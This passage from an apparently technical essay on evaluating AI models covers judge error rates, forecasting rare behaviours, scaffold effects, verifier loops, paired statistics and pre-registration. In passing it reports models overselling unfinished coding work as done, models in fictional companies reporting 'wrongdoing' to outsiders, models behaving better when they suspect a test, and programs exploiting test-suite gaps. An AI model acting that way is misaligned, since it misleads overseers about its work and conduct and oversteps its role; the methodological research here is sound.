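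Adding a second judge with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags to 89 percent, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. The same condition applies to the repeated proof checks in the olympiad pipeline. An adaptive search also raises the share of correct flags, because the behaviour is more common in the conversations it gives the judge. If 1 in 10 of those conversations shows the behaviour, 91 percent of the first judge's flags are correct. But the searcher can't distinguish correct flags from false ones, so it may drift towards conversations that mislead the judge, just as a coding model can drift towards programs that exploit gaps in a test suite.

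Validation on a few dozen transcripts can't rule this out. Gupta and colleagues chose their 40 transcripts to cover the whole range of scores, which is sensible for checking whether a judge ranks conversations as people do but provides little evidence about false flags among thousands of uneventful conversations. Even if all 40 had been free of the behaviour and the judge had flagged none, its false-flag rate could still have been as high as 7 percent.

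### From a small sample to wide use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to connect small tests to large-scale use. They sampled queries that users were expected to send and estimated the probability that the model's reply to each one would show the behaviour. Even when each probability is tiny, the risk grows with the number of queries, as the chance of success grows with the number of attempts in pass@k. If a million queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, it is practically certain to appear at least once.

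A small sample is unlikely to include the highest probabilities, which matter most, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, convert each p to −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between these values and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. They then extend the line to forecast probabilities for rarer queries. On this line, the size of log p shrinks by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, log p has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

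In tests on Claude models from 2024, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 percent when forecasting for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, so they usually erred on the side of caution. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to these may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

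These forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they assume that future queries resemble the sample. An adaptive search breaks that assumption by design, so its hits can't count as ordinary queries in the forecast.

Records of real use avoid the problem, but "ordinary use" varies too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that a judge found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8 percent of 4,788 sessions in one collection and 0.1 percent of 3,627 sessions from Transluce. The judge wrongly flagged at most about 0.1 percent of the Transluce sessions, so false alarms probably don't explain the 1.8 percent, unless something about the other sessions misled it.

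### Changing the setting around a fixed model

A behaviour's frequency can also change with the software around the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) kept three models fixed and changed only the scaffold, here a set of standing instructions. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which scaffold had been used scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. The table gives the average scores for the 12 prompts that left out important details.

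| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last scaffold contains an instruction to do exactly what the coders were scoring, so Claude's perfect score mainly shows that it followed the instruction. More interestingly, the same instruction made no difference to GPT-4o, so an evaluator who tested the scaffold on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. GPT-4o's result needs replication, because in an illustrative conversation in the paper, outside the experiment, GPT-4o under this scaffold does give its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check. The differences for Llama could be due to chance,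 and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the experiment as a small proof of principle.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the AI Security Institute studied such effects on a larger scale, with 23 models in 11 simulated environments. They measured how much 12 features of an environment raise or lower the rate of unsanctioned behaviour, rather than estimating the rate itself. Half of the features were strategic, meaning they could matter to a model pursuing its own goals, and half were not. The two groups explained about the same amount of the behaviour. Instructions to pursue a goal or to act independently had some of the largest effects, and they found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to conflicts between goals.

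Järviniemi and colleagues also guard against circular analysis, or using the same data to select a case and to measure it. Developers make this mistake when they report the best of 100 scaffold scores, as do researchers who report a behaviour's rate from the runs that led their search to a scenario instead of from fresh runs.

### Rare failures and contrived conversations

Searching for a behaviour is useful because even rare failures can occur regularly when a model is widely used. Jones and colleagues note that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in a billion queries could still happen daily. A test of a few thousand ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss it. Transluce similarly explains its catalogue by saying that surprising behaviours have become harder to find as models improve and often appear only after widespread use. For a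 failure such as encouraging self-harm, one confirmed example is enough to justify a closer look, however rare the failure is.

The main objection is that a searcher can create a situation so contrived that the target's response reveals little about its ordinary conduct. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising for a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice. Anthropic had a similar problem with Petri, whose early auditors sometimes browbeat a target into behaviour that matters only if it arises naturally. In one set of tests, targets working inside a fictional company came across wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean and the documents described it as safe. Anthropic suggests that these models were playing a part in what they took to be a story.

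An artificial scenario can also hide a behaviour, because a target that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic thinks some of Sonnet 4.5's scores on extreme scenarios understate the problem for this reason. The transcripts contain plenty of clues that the conversation is a test. For example, Petri's auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. But artificial scenarios weren't the source of the hits in at least one test, Bloom's test for self-favouring bias in Sonnet 4.5, where the unrealistic conversations produced fewer hits than the rest and removing them slightly raised the elicitation rate.

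The objection is therefore a strong one against treating a hit rate as a frequency, but a weaker one against searching at all. Anthropic has written that evaluators need to understand "how often, and in what circumstances" models might take harmful actions, and a search can help identify the circumstances. In the story example, the hit came after the user mentioned six years of work and a deadline. Plenty of real writers might do the same, so this hit deserves more concern than one that took 40 turns of pressure. An evaluator can check whether a hit is likely to matter in practice by testing many natural variations of the conversation and looking for similar ones in real use. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a different searcher might have succeeded. The peppy quirk, which GPT-5 barely brought out, is an example.

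## Designing and reporting an evaluation with a verifier loop

The success rate of a verifier loop depends on the verifier, the feedback and the limits. Evaluators should first decide what claim they want to support, then choose all three to suit it.

### The claim and a verifier to match

The design of an evaluation depends on the claim it is meant to support. To claim that a model solves 29 percent of a set of tasks alone, an evaluator needs single attempts with no verifier. To claim that a programmer with a test suite can get half of the tasks solved within five attempts, the evaluator needs a loop with the kind of tests such a programmer has. To claim that the model makes good use of test output, the evaluator needs at least two loops, one with the output and one without it. No single score can support all three claims. In its guidance for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), an international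 network of public bodies that test AI, places the objectives before the protocol and the elicitation experiments.

To support a claim about users, the loop should contain only the verifier those users have. If users have different verifiers, the evaluator can run the loop once with each and report the results separately. An answer key can still help estimate how much a perfect verifier could add, as long as the report presents that figure as an upper bound.

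### Checking the verifier by hand

A loop can turn a small error rate in the verifier into a large error in the score, so the evaluator should measure that rate before the main run. The model attempts a set of development tasks that are not in the test, the verifier grades the attempts, and a person judges a sample of them without seeing the verifier's grades. The sample has to come from the model's own attempts because reference solutions and deliberately broken ones contain few of the near misses that a verifier wrongly accepts.

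Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected attempts makes good use of the person's time, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. In this invented example, the verifier accepts 90 of 300 attempts, and the person checks 60 from each group:

| Verdict | Attempts | Checked | Verdicts found wrong | Estimated correct attempts | Estimated wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 60 | 6 | 81 | 9 |
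| Rejected | 210 | 60 | 3 | 10.5 | 199.5 |

The verifier accepts an estimated 81 of 91.5 correct attempts (89 percent) and 9 of 208.5 wrong ones (4 percent). Without the weighting, the same sample would give estimates of 95 and 10 percent.

An audit of failures alone measures the share of rejections that were wrong, which can be quite different from the share of correct work that a checker rejects. In the invented sample, the first is 5 percent and the second is 11 percent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 16 of 150 audited failures, or 10.7 percent, were the checker's mistakes. In five of the 16, a benchmark of web tasks rejected a good answer because its text didn't match the stored one. In eight, a benchmark of desktop tasks didn't accept a valid alternative way of doing the job.

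Small samples can't establish that a verifier's errors are rare. Even if the verifier rejects every wrong attempt, the sample must include about 300 of them to show that the false acceptance rate is below about 1 percent.

If the verifier combines many checks, the person should judge the combined verdict. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results, includes a benchmark in which a model judge gives 23 to 194 verdicts per task, and a run succeeds only if all are positive. If the judge wrongly failed 1 percent of the items it should pass, independently each time, a flawless run would succeed 79 percent of the time with 23 checks and 14 percent with 194.

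A verifier's error rate can also differ between the conditions, or arms, of an experiment. Li and Li found that their first check missed Lean's warning about proofs with an unproved step. Of the 3,197 accepted proofs they audited, 224 had such a step, and only 7 of those came from prompts that showed the model a failed proof. The error therefore inflated scores for fresh attempts much more than scores for repair. After fixing the check, they re-verified all 7,217 remaining accepted proofs, and every one passed. An evaluator should hand-check some accepted outputs from every arm after the main run, especially late ones, because by then the model may have learned from feedback what the verifier misses.

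### What the model reads after a failure

The evaluator should use the feedback message that the user's own tools would produce, and save its exact text. To claim that the message's content helps, the evaluator also needs a placebo arm, and should check that the placebo differs from the real message. Li and Li used wrong errors matched to the correct ones by type and length, and for 37 of DeepSeek-Prover's 137 problems the two were identical. Leaving those problems out didn't change their result, but in another experiment such an overlap could hide a real effect.

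Every retry arm should also carry the same general instructions, so that the diagnostic doesn't get the credit for their effect.

The evaluator then has to decide whether to keep failed attempts in the model's context. Many products do, and a program that is nearly right may need only a small edit. But models in several controlled experiments copied their failed attempts, and a long history uses many tokens. Li and Li recommend discarding the failed proof but leave open whether the diagnostic is then worth keeping. An evaluation of an existing product should keep whatever the product keeps. To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator can try both designs on the development tasks and choose one before the test.

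### Attempts, tokens and money

The limit on attempts should reflect how often the intended user would try again. Reporting the scores at lower limits too takes almost no extra work. Verma recorded the verdict after every retry, so one run of eight retries gave the score at every limit up to eight. About half of the total gain came within the first two retries. Scores at every limit are useful because the method that scores higher can change with the limit, as it did in the long Qwen loops.

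Measures with the same name can allow different numbers of attempts. The usual pass@1 allows only one. In *AgencyBench* (2026), a simulated user gives the agent feedback after a failure, and "Pass@1" is the share of tasks that reach the passing threshold within one round of feedback, so it can include tasks passed on a second attempt.

The same number of attempts can use very different numbers of tokens. In the long Qwen loops, repair prompts were about 80 times as long as fresh prompts, but fresh attempts produced more output, averaging 2,696 tokens compared with 1,640 for repair attempts. A total of 200,000 input and output tokens is enough for about 71 fresh attempts or 18 repair attempts.

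A third way to compare attempts is by price. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a repair attempt costs 1.3 times as much as a fresh one, although it uses 3.8 times as many tokens. A large discount on repeated input could make the repair attempt cheaper. Publishing input and output token counts separately for each arm lets readers apply their own prices. A phrase such as "matched budget" is too ambiguous to replace these counts. İşcan, for example, uses "matched output budget" to mean an equal number of generated outputs, whatever their length.

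To match tokens, the evaluator gives the loop and the baseline the same token cap on each task, and each stops when the verifier accepts an attempt or the tokens run out. Matching average token use would favour a loop that stops early. Suppose a loop solves half its tasks on the first attempt and uses five attempts on each of the others. It averages three attempts per task, but a baseline given three attempts on every task gets two fewer than the loop on the harder half.

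Matching by money works the same way, with a price for each kind of token and each check. If the verifier is a model, its tokens belong in the total. If checks are expensive, as with a human expert or a laboratory test, their cost matters even more, because cheap fresh attempts use more checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends the same kind of matching for multi-agent systems, with the same total budget for models and tools as a strong single agent.

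### A scorer outside the loop

The scorer needs evidence that the loop never used, unless the task itself is to pass the verifier's check. Verma's feedback included failing inputs from the same test suite that produced the scores. This overlap could only have helped the feedback arm, which still scored lower, so the conclusion holds. If the feedback arm had scored higher, the reason might have been that the model fitted its programs to those inputs.

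A separate scorer can still measure the wrong thing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect data from an unreliable online service. The scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicate rows, fetched every page and submitted the result, leaving the model a few blanks to fill in. The scorer checked the form of the output and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the submitted values with the correct ones. Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8.

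An evaluator can catch this kind of problem by replacing the model with a simple program and keeping the same scaffold and scorer. If the program scores nearly as well as the model, the benchmark can't support a claim about the model.

### A worked evaluation

Consider a hypothetical evaluation with 200 programming tasks, each with a small test suite like one a programmer would have. These visible tests are the verifier, and a larger hidden suite is the scorer. In the three loop arms, the model gets up to five attempts, and the loop submits the first program that passes the visible tests, or the last attempt if none does. In both feedback arms, the failed programs stay in the model's context.

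| Arm | Tasks solved, by the separate scorer | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 58 | 29 |
| Five blind attempts, with selection by the visible tests | 90 | 45 |
| Five attempts with placebo feedback | 84 | 42 |
| Five attempts with true diagnostics | 104 | 52 |

In the last arm, the visible tests accepted a program for 116 tasks, or 58 percent. Four subtractions separate the effects:

```
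attempts and selection:       90 − 58  = 32 tasks = 16 points
feedback over resampling:    104 − 90  = 14 tasks =  7 points
true over placebo content:   104 − 84  = 20 tasks = 10 points
verifier as its own scorer:  116 − 104 = 12 tasks =  6 points
```

Feedback accounts for 7 points of the 29-point gain from 58 to 116. The model would have gained 16 points without any feedback, and the other 6 exist only because the verifier did the scoring. A report that compared only 58 with 116 might attribute the whole gain to feedback.

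The placebo arm scored 3 points below blind resampling, perhaps because the failed programs and irrelevant messages did some harm. True content raised the score 10 points above the placebo arm, for a net gain of 7 over blind resampling. The net gain is the relevant figure for deciding whether to use the loop, but a study of whether the model understands diagnostics should use the 10-point difference.

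The 12 extra tasks in the verifier's count are also a net figure. If the visible tests rejected any final program that the scorer passed, they must have accepted more than 12 that the scorer failed.

These arms have the same number of attempts but may use different numbers of tokens. Suppose five attempts with feedback use as many tokens as eight blind attempts, and eight blind attempts would solve 98 tasks. Comparing the arms at equal tokens would then reduce the gain from feedback from 7 points to 3.

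### A paired interval for the gain

Both arms attempted the same 200 tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | Solved by resampling | Not solved by resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with feedback | 78 | 26 |
| Not solved with feedback | 12 | 84 |

The 78 tasks that both arms solved and the 84 that neither solved contribute nothing to the difference. The whole gain comes from the other 38, where feedback won 26 and resampling won 12. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of tasks:

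```
gain                = (b − c) / n
standard error      = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n
95 percent interval = gain ± 1.96 × standard error
```

Here the gain is 14/200, or 7 points, and the standard error is √(38 − 0.98)/200, or about 3.0 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 13 points. Feedback probably helps on tasks like these, but the benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

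Treating the two arms as if they had attempted different tasks would give an interval from about −3 to 17 points, which includes zero. Pairing the results by task removes much of the variation in difficulty, because an easy task is easy for both arms. Pairing requires the evaluator to keep the result for every task in every arm, not just the two totals, 90 and 104.

Verma used McNemar's exact test, which here calculates the probability that 38 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 12. That probability is 3.4 percent, which is reasonable evidence if the evaluator planned this one comparison. If the evaluator had tried four independent comparisons with no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 13 percent.

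Halving the interval's width would take about 800 tasks if the arms still disagreed at the same rate. A pilot can give an early estimate of that rate and reveal mistakes in the software. Verma found four such mistakes before they affected a result, including code that stripped the indentation from the model's programs and a token limit that constrained one arm but not another.

### Writing the plan down first

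An evaluator who has seen the results can find reasons to prefer a particular attempt limit, baseline or subset of tasks. Pre-registration makes such choices visible by recording the plan in a time-stamped document before data collection.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a protocol for this in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The evaluator registers the first three phases before collecting the main data and explains every departure from the plan in a final report. The evaluator also sets success criteria for the evaluation itself, such as an acceptable width for the confidence interval. For the invented evaluation, the registration would name 104 against 90 as the main comparison, fix the limits, the scorer and the rule for choosing placebo messages, and include the results of the hand check.

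Two common objections to pre-registration are that it takes too much work at the start and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that early planning avoids expensive surprises, and that evaluators may still explore or change the plan if they disclose it. They accept that the protocol suits some work badly, including evaluations with very short deadlines, purely exploratory studies and routine tests with settled methods. An evaluator could still cheat by registering a plan after seeing the data, but Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that someone with finished data can't make.

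These replies are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from medicine and other sciences. Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show that the steps fit many kinds of evaluation, but they don't test whether the protocol makes AI evaluations more reliable.

Li and Li show how to pre-register an evaluation with a loop. They wrote five time-stamped documents, completing each one before they generated the data it covered, and named a main comparison in each. Their tables label every later comparison as registered or exploratory, and they disclose that two arms predated the registrations. The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol includes some of the same safeguards. Its researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot, and share both positive and negative results.

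### What the report should contain

Published results often omit basic settings that affect a loop. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of the public record of AI evaluations, reports that 95.6 percent of entries omit the maximum output length and 93.9 percent omit the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. A low maximum can cut off long answers, and at a temperature of zero, blind retries may all produce the same output. In the same analysis, every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

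Carro and colleagues make a related complaint about recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers explain very little in these cards about why they chose the benchmarks they report or whether they also ran others.

Some proposals grade reports for completeness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives one point for each criterion a report meets and half a point for partial compliance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with that standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) also uses half marks, and gives the original SWE-bench paper half a mark for its inference settings. The SWE-bench paper states that each model generated a single patch per problem but omits the random seed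 and the evaluation date, among other details. Of these facts, the single patch is the most important for comparing the evaluation with one that uses a verifier loop.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* comes closest to covering verifier loops. Its minimum standard for agent evaluations includes the retries and verifiers, repeated trials, costs and an archive of the agent's actions. The standard also separates tasks that an agent technically completed from those that an outside check confirmed.

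A compact table can cover what is specific to the loop. This one uses the invented evaluation, with the error rates from the invented hand check:

| Entry | In the invented evaluation | Reading error that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The visible test suite | Taking 52 percent as the model's unaided success rate |
| Its knowledge | Tests that a programmer would have, with no reference solution | Expecting the same result for users who have no tests |
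| Measured errors | Accepts 89 percent of correct programs and 4 percent of wrong ones | Treating every accepted program as correct |
| Message | Failing input, expected output and actual output, with failed programs in view | Crediting the model with information that the message supplied |
| Attempts | Up to five, stopping at the first acceptance; five blind attempts solved 90 tasks | Crediting feedback with the gain from extra attempts |
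| Budget | Five attempts with feedback use as many tokens as eight blind ones | Assuming that equal attempts cost the same |
| Scorer | A separate hidden test suite, which passed 104 tasks | Reporting the verifier's count of 116 as the result |
| Single-attempt result | 58 of 200 tasks, by the same scorer | Expecting one query to succeed as often as the loop |
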